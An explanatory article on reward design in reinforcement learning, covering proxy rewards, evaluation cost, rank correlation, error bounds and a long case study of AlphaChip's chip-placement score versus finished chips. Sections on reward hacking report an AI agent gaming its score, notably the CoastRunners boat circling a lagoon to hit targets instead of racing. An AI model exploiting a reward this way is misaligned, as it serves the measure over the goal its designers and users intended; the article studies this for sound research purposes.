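# Reward design in reinforcement learning: why a reward must track the real goal and be cheap to compute

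## What a reward does, and why it must be both faithful and cheap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores what it did, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. It is not given correct answers to copy. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go, control robots and lay out computer chips, and developers of chatbots and coding assistants now rely on it heavily.

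A reward is a number that scores a result. In Go it is easy to design, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, because a computer can tell at once who has won. Most useful tasks are harder to score. Finding out whether a chip layout is good can take hours of computation, and finding out whether a diet is healthy takes years. Because training needs the score many thousands of times, designers often replace the true objective, the result they want, with a proxy reward that is easier to compute. Training then improves the proxy, and whether it also improves the true objective depends on how well the two agree.

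### From a score to a change in behavior

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the system observes the current state of its surroundings (such as a board position or a camera image), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward over a rollout.

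Later rewards usually count for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020) use money as an example in *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At γ = 0.95, 95 dollars today are worth as much as 100 tomorrow.

Many current training methods are policy-gradient methods. The policy has adjustable parameters, written θ, and the aim is to nudge them in whatever direction raises the average return J. That direction is

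$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) \,\right]$$

The term π_θ(a) is the probability that the policy gave to what it did, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to change θ to make that behavior more likely. R is the return that followed, and 𝔼 is an average over rollouts. So the algorithm tries something, computes this gradient, and moves θ along it by an amount proportional to the return.

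Suppose a policy has one parameter, θ, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and right otherwise. θ starts at 0, so both directions are equally likely. The policy goes left and earns a reward of 1. The gradient of the logarithm of the probability of going left is 0.5, so with a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the chance of going left rises from 50% to 62%. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing. A reward of 10 would have pushed the chance above 99% after a single try, so the scale of a reward matters as well as its meaning. When Goldie and Mirhoseini rewarded short running times, the wide variation in those times interfered with learning, so they used the square root instead.

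The reward R enters the formula only as a multiplier, so the method works the same way whether the reward comes from a stopwatch, a simulator or a human judge. But each rollout yields only one noisy number, and a reliable average takes a great many rollouts. In the plain form of the method, these rollouts must also come from the current policy, so every update requires new scores.

### Two requirements

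Goldie and Mirhoseini, then at Google Brain, drew their advice on rewards from placement problems, which involve assigning the parts of a system to a limited set of places. Examples include assigning a neural network's operations to processors, or blocks of circuitry to positions on a chip (covered in detail in later sections). Above all, they advised that a reward should track the real goal and take little computation.

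A reward should be fast to evaluate, because training often needs tens or hundreds of thousands of evaluations before it settles. The speed required depends on the problem, but by one estimate, anything under a second would work for nearly all of them. A reward should also correlate strongly with the true objective, since otherwise "we are solving the wrong problem". In the example of dividing a neural network among processors, the true measure was the time one training step took. A proxy could combine the memory load on each processor, the number of connections between processors, and the imbalance of work among them.

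Their count of evaluations also holds in a very different field. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes training language models to reason, reports a run that used 32 questions per training step and sampled 16 answers to each. That means scoring 512 answers before the model is updated once, and more than 100,000 over 200 steps.

The time, computing or labor that one reward takes is therefore multiplied by roughly 100,000. The table shows the waiting time if the evaluations run one after another on one machine, or 512 at a time.

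| Time per evaluation | 100,000 in sequence | 512 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | under 2 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 second | 28 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 minute | 69 days | 3 hours |
| 1 hour | 11 years | 8 days |
| 1 year | 100,000 years | 196 years |

If each evaluation takes an hour, training on one machine is not feasible. Using 512 machines cuts the wait to eight days, but training is still very expensive because it uses 100,000 machine-hours.

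Later writers state much the same requirements. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: agreement on what counts as good, checks that take seconds, many checks at once, low noise, and a graded score instead of pass or fail. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks for language models. One interviewee set a stricter standard for faithfulness than Goldie and Mirhoseini had, saying that a high reward must mean the model really solved the task.

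### Three ways to be slow

The word "slow" covers three different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

Long computation is the plainest. A simulation or an analysis takes hours, and more machines, better code or a rougher approximation will shorten it.

Faster computers do not help when the delay comes from waiting for the outcome. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population, though the test involves very little computing. Running many trials in parallel helps only up to a point, because the policy cannot improve until a batch of results is in. In the last row of the table, even running 512 year-long trials at once leaves a wait of two centuries.

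A sparse reward may take only a microsecond to compute, but it has the same value, often zero, for nearly all attempts, so it seldom distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and that designers commonly replace it with a denser one found by trial and error. One common way to make a reward denser is reward shaping, which adds rewards for partial progress.

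A reward can be too sparse to learn from. Barber and Denain report that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because the usual algorithms compare attempts at the same task and need at least one to differ. Several of their interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. With 16 attempts per question and a success rate of 1 in 64, all 16 attempts fail 78% of the time, and the computation spent on them is wasted. Goldie and Mirhoseini describe the extreme case in placement, where training fails if every early layout breaks the rules and receives the same large penalty, because the score doesn't distinguish near misses from hopeless layouts.

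### Agreement in rank

Researchers often use rank correlation to measure how well a reward tracks the true objective, because optimization mostly depends on which of two options is better. Rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when two measures put the same items in more similar orders.

Suppose the true order of five designs, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, E, and a proxy ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs, the proxy orders eight correctly and reverses two (A with B, and D with E). Kendall's rank correlation is the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which gives (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rank correlation uses how far each design has moved. Four designs have moved one place each, so the squared moves add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Because the two measures can differ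 for the same ordering, a reported rank correlation means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

Neither version accounts for where in the ranking the mistakes are. A proxy scores 0.9 on Spearman's measure whether it swaps only D and E or only A and B. Swapping D and E is harmless to someone who will build the top-ranked design, but swapping A and B would lead them to build the wrong one.

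A perfect rank correlation does not guarantee quick learning either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human judgments. Developers usually grade a reward model by the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. The paper proves that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, because the policy gradient then almost vanishes. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum time tenfold. Consistent with this proof, experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters found that a less accurate reward that spread the scores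 further apart could train a model faster than a more accurate one. In some runs a proxy even did better than the true reward. The spread also depends on the policy, so a reward model that trains one language model well may be nearly useless for another.

### What a small error everywhere can cost

Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε for every state and action. Over a rollout, the errors, discounted by γ at each step, add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so any fixed policy's proxy return is within that amount of its true return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, treat this as one part of a standard result about learning from imperfect models.

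Training, however, compares policies, so the error can count twice. Let T be the truly best policy and P the best policy according to the proxy.

- The proxy may underrate T by up to ε/(1 − γ).
- P scores at least as well as T on the proxy, since it is the proxy's best.
- The proxy may overrate P by up to ε/(1 − γ).

Put together, the true return of P is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of T.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Optimizing a proxy that is never off by more than 0.1 can then reduce the true return by at most 2 × 0.1/0.01 = 20. The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose the policy chooses at every step between an option truly worth 0.60 and one worth 0.41, and the proxy scores them 0.50 and 0.51. Both scores are within 0.1 of the true values, but the worse option scores higher, and a policy that always takes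 it earns a return of 41 instead of 60. At ε = 0.5 the bound equals the largest possible return, 100, so it no longer limits the loss.

In practice the damage is usually much smaller. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a bound with the same ε/(1 − γ) term, plus a term for errors in a learned model of the environment, on 525 artificial problems. The bound held in all of them. It overstated the real gap about 65-fold in the median case, though it was almost exact in a few.

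The kind of error matters too. Timor and colleagues showed that random reward noise that averages to zero leaves the policy gradient correct on average. It only adds scatter, which shrinks with more rollouts. For a fixed budget, their upper bound on this scatter is proportional to the price of scoring one rollout times the variance of the noise. Suppose a one-dollar rating has a variance of 1, for a product of 1. A four-dollar rating with a variance of 0.5 is a worse buy because its product is 2, but with a variance of 0.1 its product is 0.4 and it is the better buy.

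More rollouts do not correct systematic error. If a proxy overrates the same behavior every time, they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Goldie and Mirhoseini recommend averaging several proxies, which reduces the error as long as the proxies are not all wrong in the same direction.

### One bad option in a thousand

The 2ε/(1 − γ) bound applies only when the proxy is close to the true reward everywhere, which designers can rarely establish. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many realistic cases a proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Designers can instead check how well the two agree on a sample of ordinary behavior, but this gives much weaker assurance.

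Suppose 1,000 options have true values that rise in equal steps from 0 to 0.999, and a proxy scores 999 of them exactly right but gives the worthless one a score of 1. The proxy's average error is 0.001. Its rank correlation with the true values is 0.996 by Kendall's measure and 0.994 by Spearman's, which is better than almost any proxy in practical use. Yet an optimizer that takes the highest score will choose the worthless option every time, while someone choosing at random would pick it once in a thousand tries on average.

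A weaker optimizer does better. Suppose a program draws some options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true value of its choice averages 0.50 with one draw, 0.90 with 10 and 0.94 with 30. With more draws, the proxy's flaw lowers the average, to 0.90 with 100 draws and 0.37 with 1,000. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same pattern in training, where the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls while the proxy is still improving. (Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Stopping early guards against this fall, but it can also forfeit true reward that further training would have gained.

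Laidlaw and colleagues made the dependence on ordinary behavior part of their definitions. A proxy, in their sense, is a reward that correlates with the true one over the behavior of some base policy, for example typical human conduct. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward. They also proved how much a correlation r can guarantee. With gains measured in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

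$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from that of the base policy. In the example of the thousand options, with random choice as the base policy, r is 0.994. But χ² is 999, because the optimizer always takes an option that the base policy takes once in a thousand times. The formula then allows a true loss of 1.74 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 1.73.

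In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return on one while lowering it on the other. In their toy example, the true reward is 1 for each of three rooms a robot cleans. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher return for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is a strict standard, as they acknowledge, because a proxy fails if any policy change raises its return while lowering the true return, even if training would never lead to that change.

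Training sometimes finds a way to earn a high reward without achieving the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The goal is to finish the course quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, which is reasonable for a player who follows the course. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

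In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) interpret the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. They also note that a weaker algorithm may miss such a loophole and end up closer to what the designer intended, so getting the reward right can matter more as algorithms improve.

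## Chip layout: how an evaluation that takes hours became a fast score

Goldie and Mirhoseini faced the conflict between the two requirements when they used reinforcement learning to lay out computer chips at Google. Design software takes hours to measure how good a layout is, so they and their colleagues trained on a score based on simple geometry, which was much faster to compute.

### The task

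Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core, and lay out each block separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made components (typically memories), and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. The netlist records all these parts and the connections, or nets, among them. Each net joins two or more parts.

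Chip layout means positioning every part so that the finished chip uses little power, runs fast and takes up little area. Parts must not overlap, and the wires between them need room. Standard cells are so small that existing programs can treat them as points and place them well. Macros are harder to place because they are larger, and human experts usually placed them by trial and error. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes designers who waited up to 72 hours for one layout to be evaluated, adjusted it, and repeated this for months. Trying every layout is infeasible because even 1,000 items on 1,000 positions allow more than 10^2500 arrangements, compared with about 10^360 for the game of Go.

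The 2021 article appeared in *Nature*, a year after a preprint by the same team. Google released code for the method in 2022 under the name Circuit Training and later renamed it AlphaChip. Google DeepMind reports in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that it has used the method on several generations of its AI processors. Outside researchers dispute how the method's layouts compare with those of other methods.

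### Why the true reward takes hours

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020 preprint) defines the true reward as the output of commercial design software, which takes many hours and sometimes more than a day to evaluate one layout. The software has to finish most of the chip before it can measure anything, because power and delay depend on the final wiring. Starting from the macro positions, it places millions of standard cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, finds a path for every wire, and then adjusts the design to speed up signals that arrive late.

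The software also returns several numbers, and Mirhoseini and colleagues state that no single one captures the quality of a layout. They report area, power, wirelength, congestion and lateness. In their 2021 tests, a layout was unusable if its slowest signal missed its deadline by much more than 150 picoseconds, or if congestion exceeded 1%. A training reward therefore had to combine these concerns into one number and be fast to compute.

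According to the preprint, training needs hundreds of thousands of examples and a reward that takes a few milliseconds to compute. The *Nature* article gives the number of examples as tens of thousands. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports a suggested 200 rounds of training, with 1,024 layouts per round in an early version of the released code and 256 in a later one. That makes about 205,000 layouts in the early version, which fits the preprint's figure, and 51,000 in the later one, which fits the *Nature* article's.

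Even with many machines in parallel, computing the true reward would take too long. Cheng and colleagues ran 400 rounds of 256 layouts with 256 workers, so each worker evaluated 400 layouts. On Ariane, a small open-source processor that researchers often use as a test, the run took 36 hours with the fast score. If each evaluation had taken a worker 24 hours, the run would have taken 400 days.

The fast score probably took longer to compute than the target of a few milliseconds. Groeneveld, a chip-design specialist outside the project, estimated in 2022 that one training iteration took about a second. The commercial software took 4 to 8 hours, so the fast score was still roughly 14,000 to 29,000 times faster.

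### A rough version of the chip

Most of the speed comes from scoring a much simpler chip than the real one. Before training, a program groups the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters, leaving as few connections between clusters as it can. Each cluster then counts as a single object, and every wire that leaves it is treated as starting at its center. The score therefore leaves out the position of each cell and the length of all wiring inside a cluster.

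Chang, Tseng and colleagues (2022) measured this loss in a similar system at the chip company MediaTek, in *Flexible Multiple-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Chip Placement*. They took the 20 best macro layouts from an industrial program and computed wirelength and congestion for each, with and without clustering. On one test circuit, 3,000 clusters were enough to keep the correlation between the clustered and unclustered scores above 0.85. This check isolates the effect of clustering because it compares the simplified score with the same score on the full netlist, not with a finished chip.

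With fewer than 5,000 clusters, their reward took under 10 seconds to compute for each layout. That is slow by Google's standard, but they still trained on 300,000 to 400,000 layouts. Scoring 400,000 layouts at 10 seconds each takes about five and a half hours when the work is split across their 200 processor threads.

Google's method also divides the block into a coarse grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and puts the center of each macro on the center of a grid cell. The policy then chooses from about 900 positions instead of a continuous range, but it places macros less precisely. The Ariane test layout is about 1.35 millimeters wide in one older manufacturing technology, so 30 columns would make each grid cell 45 micrometers wide. A macro could end up about 22 micrometers from its best position in each direction.

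The policy places the macros one at a time, from largest to smallest, so that the large ones still fit. A simple physical simulation then positions the clusters. Connections act as springs that pull harder the farther they stretch, and overlapping objects repel each other. Google had released this part of the code only in compiled form, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the details in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. All clusters start at the center of the block. At each step, the program adds up the forces on each cluster and moves it a limited distance in the resulting direction, while the macros stay fixed.

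Suppose a cluster has three wires to a macro at position 0 and one wire to a macro at position 8. The spring forces balance where 3x = 8 − x, at position 2, which gives a total wire length of 3 × 2 + 6 = 12. Placing the cluster right beside the first macro would cut the total to about 8, so the spring method does not minimize wire length even in this small case. But it is fast, and it only has to show roughly where the cells will go. After training, the commercial software places every cell itself, without using the clusters.

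### Wirelength

The main part of the score is half-perimeter wirelength, which chip designers have long used as a quick estimate of wire length. For each net, the program draws the smallest upright rectangle around all the points the net must connect, called pins, and adds the rectangle's width to its height. For a net with pins at (1,1), (4,2) and (3,6), the horizontal positions run from 1 to 4 and the vertical ones from 1 to 6, so the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8.

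The formula in both Google papers adds 1 for each axis, which gives 10:

$$\text{HPWL} = (x_{\max} - x_{\min} + 1) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min} + 1)$$

The extra 2 per net doesn't change which layout scores best, because every layout of a block has the same nets. TILOS's *Our Progress*, a log of the work to replicate Google's code, describes the released version as taking each net's width plus height and multiplying it by a weight for connections that start from clusters. The program then averages over all nets and divides by the width plus height of the whole block. A wirelength cost of 0.1 therefore means the average net spans about a tenth of the block.

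For the three pins above, the estimate of 8 is also the true minimum for wires that run only horizontally and vertically. Wires from the three pins can meet at (3,2), with lengths of 3, 1 and 4. With more pins, the estimate can be too low. For four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 4, the estimate is still 8, but the shortest wiring that joins them has length 12. The Google papers use a factor that grows with the number of pins to partly correct for this.

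Wirelength is a sensible proxy because long wires consume power and delay signals. But the estimate leaves out the detours real wires must make around macros and crowded areas. It also treats all nets alike, while a chip's speed depends on its slowest signal path. Suppose one layout has 100 nets of length 10, and another has 99 nets of length 9 and one of length 109. Both total 1,000, but the long wire in the second layout may force the whole chip to run slower.

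### Congestion and density

A layout with short wires is useless if the wires don't fit. Each grid cell has room for a limited number of horizontal and vertical wires. To estimate demand, the program ignores nets that stay within one grid cell and sends every other net along a fixed route. A net between two grid cells takes an L-shaped path, and Cheng and colleagues found that the released code splits a net touching more than three grid cells into separate L-shaped paths from its source. The program then smooths this wiring demand across neighboring cells and adds the wiring space that macros block.

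The congestion cost is the average over the most congested cells, the top 10% in Google's papers and the top 5% in the reconstructed code. An average over the whole block would understate crowding because empty regions would offset crowded ones. But even the average over the most congested cells can hide one severely overcrowded cell. On a grid of 900 cells, the top 10% is 90 cells. Ignoring the smoothing, suppose one of them needs twice the available space and the other 89 need 70% of it. Their average is 71.4%. A layout in which all 90 need 72% gets a slightly worse score, even though all its wires fit.

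The estimate can also be too pessimistic because it assumes fixed routes. Real routing software can send a wire around a crowded area or choose the other of the two possible L shapes, so some of the estimated congestion would not occur in the finished chip.

Density is the share of a grid cell's area that parts occupy. The preprint used it only as a limit of 0.6. Before each move, the program finds the grid cells where placing the next macro would exceed the limit and sets the probability of choosing them to zero. This prevents most rule-breaking layouts, so early attempts in training don't all earn the same penalty. The *Nature* article kept the limit and also added density to the score. In the reconstructed code, this term is the average density of the densest 10% of cells. It measures how full an area is, but not whether the parts there can be arranged without overlap.

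### One number at the end

After the last macro and the clusters are in place, the program computes the reward:

$$R = -\left(\text{wirelength} + \lambda \cdot \text{congestion} + \gamma \cdot \text{density}\right)$$

Every move before the last earns 0. The version of Ariane in these tests has 133 macros, so the policy makes 132 moves before it receives a reward. Chang and colleagues call such a reward highly sparse. Nearly every complete layout gets a different score, so the policy can still learn which attempts were better, but it gets no direct information about which of the 133 moves helped.

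A single reward at the end needs only one run of the spring simulation per layout, and it scores the complete arrangement instead of a partly filled block. The program could also have received rewards along the way, since Goldie and Mirhoseini point out that it can measure changes in wirelength and congestion while it is still placing parts.

To help the policy handle unfamiliar chips, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict the fast score of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 from each of five blocks. They then reused most of this network inside the policy. The fast score was therefore used twice in training, first as the prediction target from which the network learned to represent a chip, and then as the policy's reward.

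### The choice of weights

The weights λ and γ set how much extra wire is acceptable to relieve crowding. Their reported values vary widely. Mirhoseini and colleagues report 0.01 for both in *Nature*. Cheng and colleagues found 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density in the released code, and Google engineers later advised them to use 0.5 for both.

In six training runs on Ariane by Cheng and colleagues, the average costs were 0.105 for wirelength, 0.949 for congestion and 0.525 for density. The table shows how much each would contribute to the total for these layouts (shares may not sum to 100% because of rounding).

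| Weights | Congestion (λ) | Density (γ) | Share from wirelength | Share from congestion | Share from density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* article | 0.01 | 0.01 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Released code | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10% | 43% | 48% |
| Later advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 56% | 31% |

The score depends mostly on wirelength with the *Nature* weights and mostly on crowding with the other two sets, so the choice of weights can change which layout scores better. Suppose layout X has values of 0.100 for wirelength and 1.00 for congestion, layout Y has 0.106 and 0.90, and their densities are equal. Lower values are better. Under the *Nature* weights, X scores better because its wirelength advantage of 0.006 outweighs its congestion penalty of 0.001. Under the other weights, the congestion penalty is 0.05, so Y scores better.

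The weights also affect whether the penalty for failing to complete a layout is large enough. Farama Foundation's *CircuitTraining Ariane v0*, a benchmark version of the task, combines the *Nature* weights with a reward of −1 for failure. A complete layout with the costs above would earn about −0.12, so failure is clearly worse. With the weights in the released code, the same layout would earn −1.10, which is worse than the −1 for failure. The early release did use −1, according to Cheng and colleagues, and a later version lowered it to −4. At −4, failure is worse than this layout under any of the three sets of weights.

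Designers can tune the weights by running the slow software on a few finished layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues did this for one block and found that a higher congestion weight reduced congestion up to a point but lengthened the wires. They judged 0.1 the best compromise, ten times the value in their main experiments. Chang and colleagues made one trade-off an input to the policy, so an engineer could adjust it without retraining. The trade-off was between wirelength and congestion, taken together, and closeness to positions chosen by an engineer.

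Giving a term more weight does not guarantee a better chip by that measure. Cheng and colleagues tried different weights on two older test circuits, using simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements. Moving from 0.5 and 0.5 to the *Nature* weights cut the wirelength cost on one circuit by 13%. But after another program had placed all the individual cells, half-perimeter wirelength was 11% higher. The second circuit had a smaller discrepancy in the same direction. With reinforcement learning, both measures improved on both circuits, so the problem does not always appear.

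### Does combining several proxies reduce the error?

Goldie and Mirhoseini recommend averaging several proxies to reduce the error and to keep the policy from overfitting to any one of them.

To see how much the error shrinks, suppose n proxies estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

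$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging four proxies with independent errors cuts the error to √(1/4) = 0.5 times that of a single proxy. If the errors correlate at 0.8, averaging cuts it by only 8%, to √(3.4/4) = 0.92. Adding more proxies of the same kind barely helps, because even an unlimited number would leave an error of √0.8 = 0.89. Two proxies with independent errors do better, at 0.71.

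The errors in Google's three terms are probably not independent, because the program computes all three from the same clusters, on the same grid, after the same spring simulation. If the simulation puts a cluster where the commercial software would never put its cells, wirelength, congestion and density can all be wrong.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit further. If each term is off by the same percentage, independently of the others, then with the shares in the table, the total's percentage error is 88% as large as each term's under the *Nature* weights and 66% as large under the later advice. With three equal shares, it would be 58% as large.

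The other reason for combining proxies is stronger here, because the three terms conflict. A policy that minimized wirelength alone would pack connected parts as tightly as the rules allowed. That raises density and often congestion, so a score that includes all three terms penalizes such a layout. This protection doesn't require the terms to have independent errors, only that at least one gets worse when the policy exploits another. It doesn't work against a flaw that improves all three at once, such as a spring simulation that spreads the clusters more neatly than the commercial software can spread the real cells.

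## Chip layout: how well the fast score predicts the finished chip

Checking Google's fast score against the finished chip takes hours per layout. Cheng and colleagues made this check twice, on layouts from Google's released code. They ran commercial design software on each layout through the final routing of the wires, then recorded the area of the standard cells, the length of routed wire, the power, and two measures of timing. Worst lateness is how far the slowest signal misses its deadline, and total lateness adds up the misses of all late signals. (Engineers call them worst negative slack and total negative slack.)

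### Fifteen layouts, then thirty

The 2023 test used 15 layouts of Ariane, the small open-source processor, in an old 45-nanometer technology, all with a proxy cost below 0.9. Proxy cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. For their updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025, Cheng and colleagues used 30 layouts of Ariane in an academic model of a 7-nanometer technology, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between proxy cost and each final measurement.

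| Final measurement | 15 layouts, 45 nm | 30 layouts, 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-cell area | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Routed wirelength | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Worst lateness | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total lateness | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Fifteen layouts form 105 pairs. A correlation of 0.26 means the score ordered 66 pairs correctly by routed wirelength and 39 incorrectly. For area, it ordered 52 correctly and 53 incorrectly, about what chance would give.

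These samples are small. If the score were unrelated to the finished chip, about one test in twenty would still give a correlation beyond ±0.38 with 15 layouts, or beyond ±0.25 with 30. So none of the 2023 figures is clearly different from zero, though the true correlation could still be moderate. In the second test, the correlations for wirelength and power are larger than chance would usually produce, but those for area and timing are not.

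The second test also somewhat supports the advice to combine proxies. The full score correlated with routed wirelength at 0.40, compared with 0.36 for its wirelength term alone and 0.30 for each of the congestion and density terms. In the 2023 test, however, the wirelength term alone did better than the full score, at 0.32 compared with 0.26.

### Restricted range

Both tests left out bad layouts, which lowers the correlation. A proxy can separate bad layouts from good ones and still fail to rank the good ones, because the differences among good layouts are no larger than the proxy's errors.

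Suppose a proxy has an ordinary (straight-line) correlation of r with the truth across all layouts, with errors of similar size everywhere. If the selected layouts have only a fraction u of the original spread in proxy score, the correlation among them is

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 across the full range of layouts, it falls to 0.20 among layouts with a tenth of the original spread. The proxy is as accurate as before, but the differences between the layouts are smaller relative to its errors.

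Google's score does seem to reflect large differences between layouts. Cheng and colleagues made a test circuit from two copies of Google's version of Ariane. Training from scratch produced a layout with a proxy cost of 0.876, and starting from Google's pre-trained model produced one with 0.735. After a commercial program had placed the standard cells, the estimated wirelength was 55% longer for the layout trained from scratch.

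But training ends with layouts that all score well. Nine full training runs on the 7-nanometer Ariane finished with proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965, a difference of about 3%, while their total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, almost sixfold. An engineer choosing among the nine would care much more about the lateness than the score.

It is still uncertain how badly the score ranks such layouts. In the published figures for these nine runs, the Kendall correlation between proxy cost and total lateness is 0.72, far above the 0.09 for the 30 layouts of the same circuit. Nine layouts are very few, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either correlation.

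Timing itself is also erratic. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues changed only the random seed used to group standard cells into clusters, then optimized each layout by simulated annealing (the search by random changes). Four of the five layouts had a worst lateness of 95 to 104 picoseconds, and the fifth had 398. The fifth layout's proxy cost was 0.937, compared with 0.917 to 0.923 for the others. A score built from coarse geometry is unlikely to predict such a jump in lateness.

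### A better score and a worse chip

Proxy costs differed widely on BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, so restricted range cannot explain the results there. Cheng and colleagues compared six ways of placing BlackParrot's macros in the 45-nanometer technology. Two used AlphaChip (the later name for Google's method), one with pre-training and one without. RePlAce is an academic program that treats the parts of a chip like electric charges that push each other apart.

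| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Worst lateness (ps) | Total lateness (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 205 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

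Pre-trained AlphaChip has a much better proxy cost than the human experts, but its chip needs 28% more wire than theirs and has 4.6 times their total lateness. Simulated annealing has the best proxy cost and the most total lateness. Of the 15 pairs of methods, ranking by proxy cost gives the same order as routed wirelength for six pairs and the same order as total lateness for only two.

The error came from the score's congestion and density terms, each weighted 0.5. The experts' layout was better on wirelength, at 0.054 against 0.066 for pre-trained AlphaChip, but worse on congestion (1.260 against 1.053) and especially density (1.158 against 0.755). Yet the routing software completed both layouts without breaking any design rules, so the score heavily penalized the experts' layout for a problem that never arose. With the weights of 0.01 from the *Nature* article, the experts' layout would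 have had the better score, 0.078 against 0.084.

BlackParrot at 45 nanometers is an extreme case. In the 7-nanometer version, simulated annealing again had the best proxy cost, and this time it had less total lateness than pre-trained AlphaChip (425 nanoseconds against 1,449). But the mismatch between proxy cost and wirelength was general. Across three circuits in three technologies, the commercial placer produced the shortest routed wires in eight of nine cases but never the best proxy cost.

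### The dispute over AlphaChip

In a 2024 reply titled *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and senior Google researcher Jeff Dean argued that the 2023 study had not tested their method properly. Cheng and colleagues changed their experiments in response.

| Objection | 2023 study | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Training from scratch only | Google's pre-trained model, plus models the group pre-trained itself |
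| Too little computing | 26 parallel jobs to collect layouts | 256 jobs (Google used 512) |
| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds | 400 rounds, with repeats of failed runs |
| Outdated chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometers | Two sets of 7-nanometer tests added |

The reply also objected that the study had not passed peer review and had reimplemented much of the method. The updated assessment went through two rounds of review and used Google's own program to compute every reported proxy cost.

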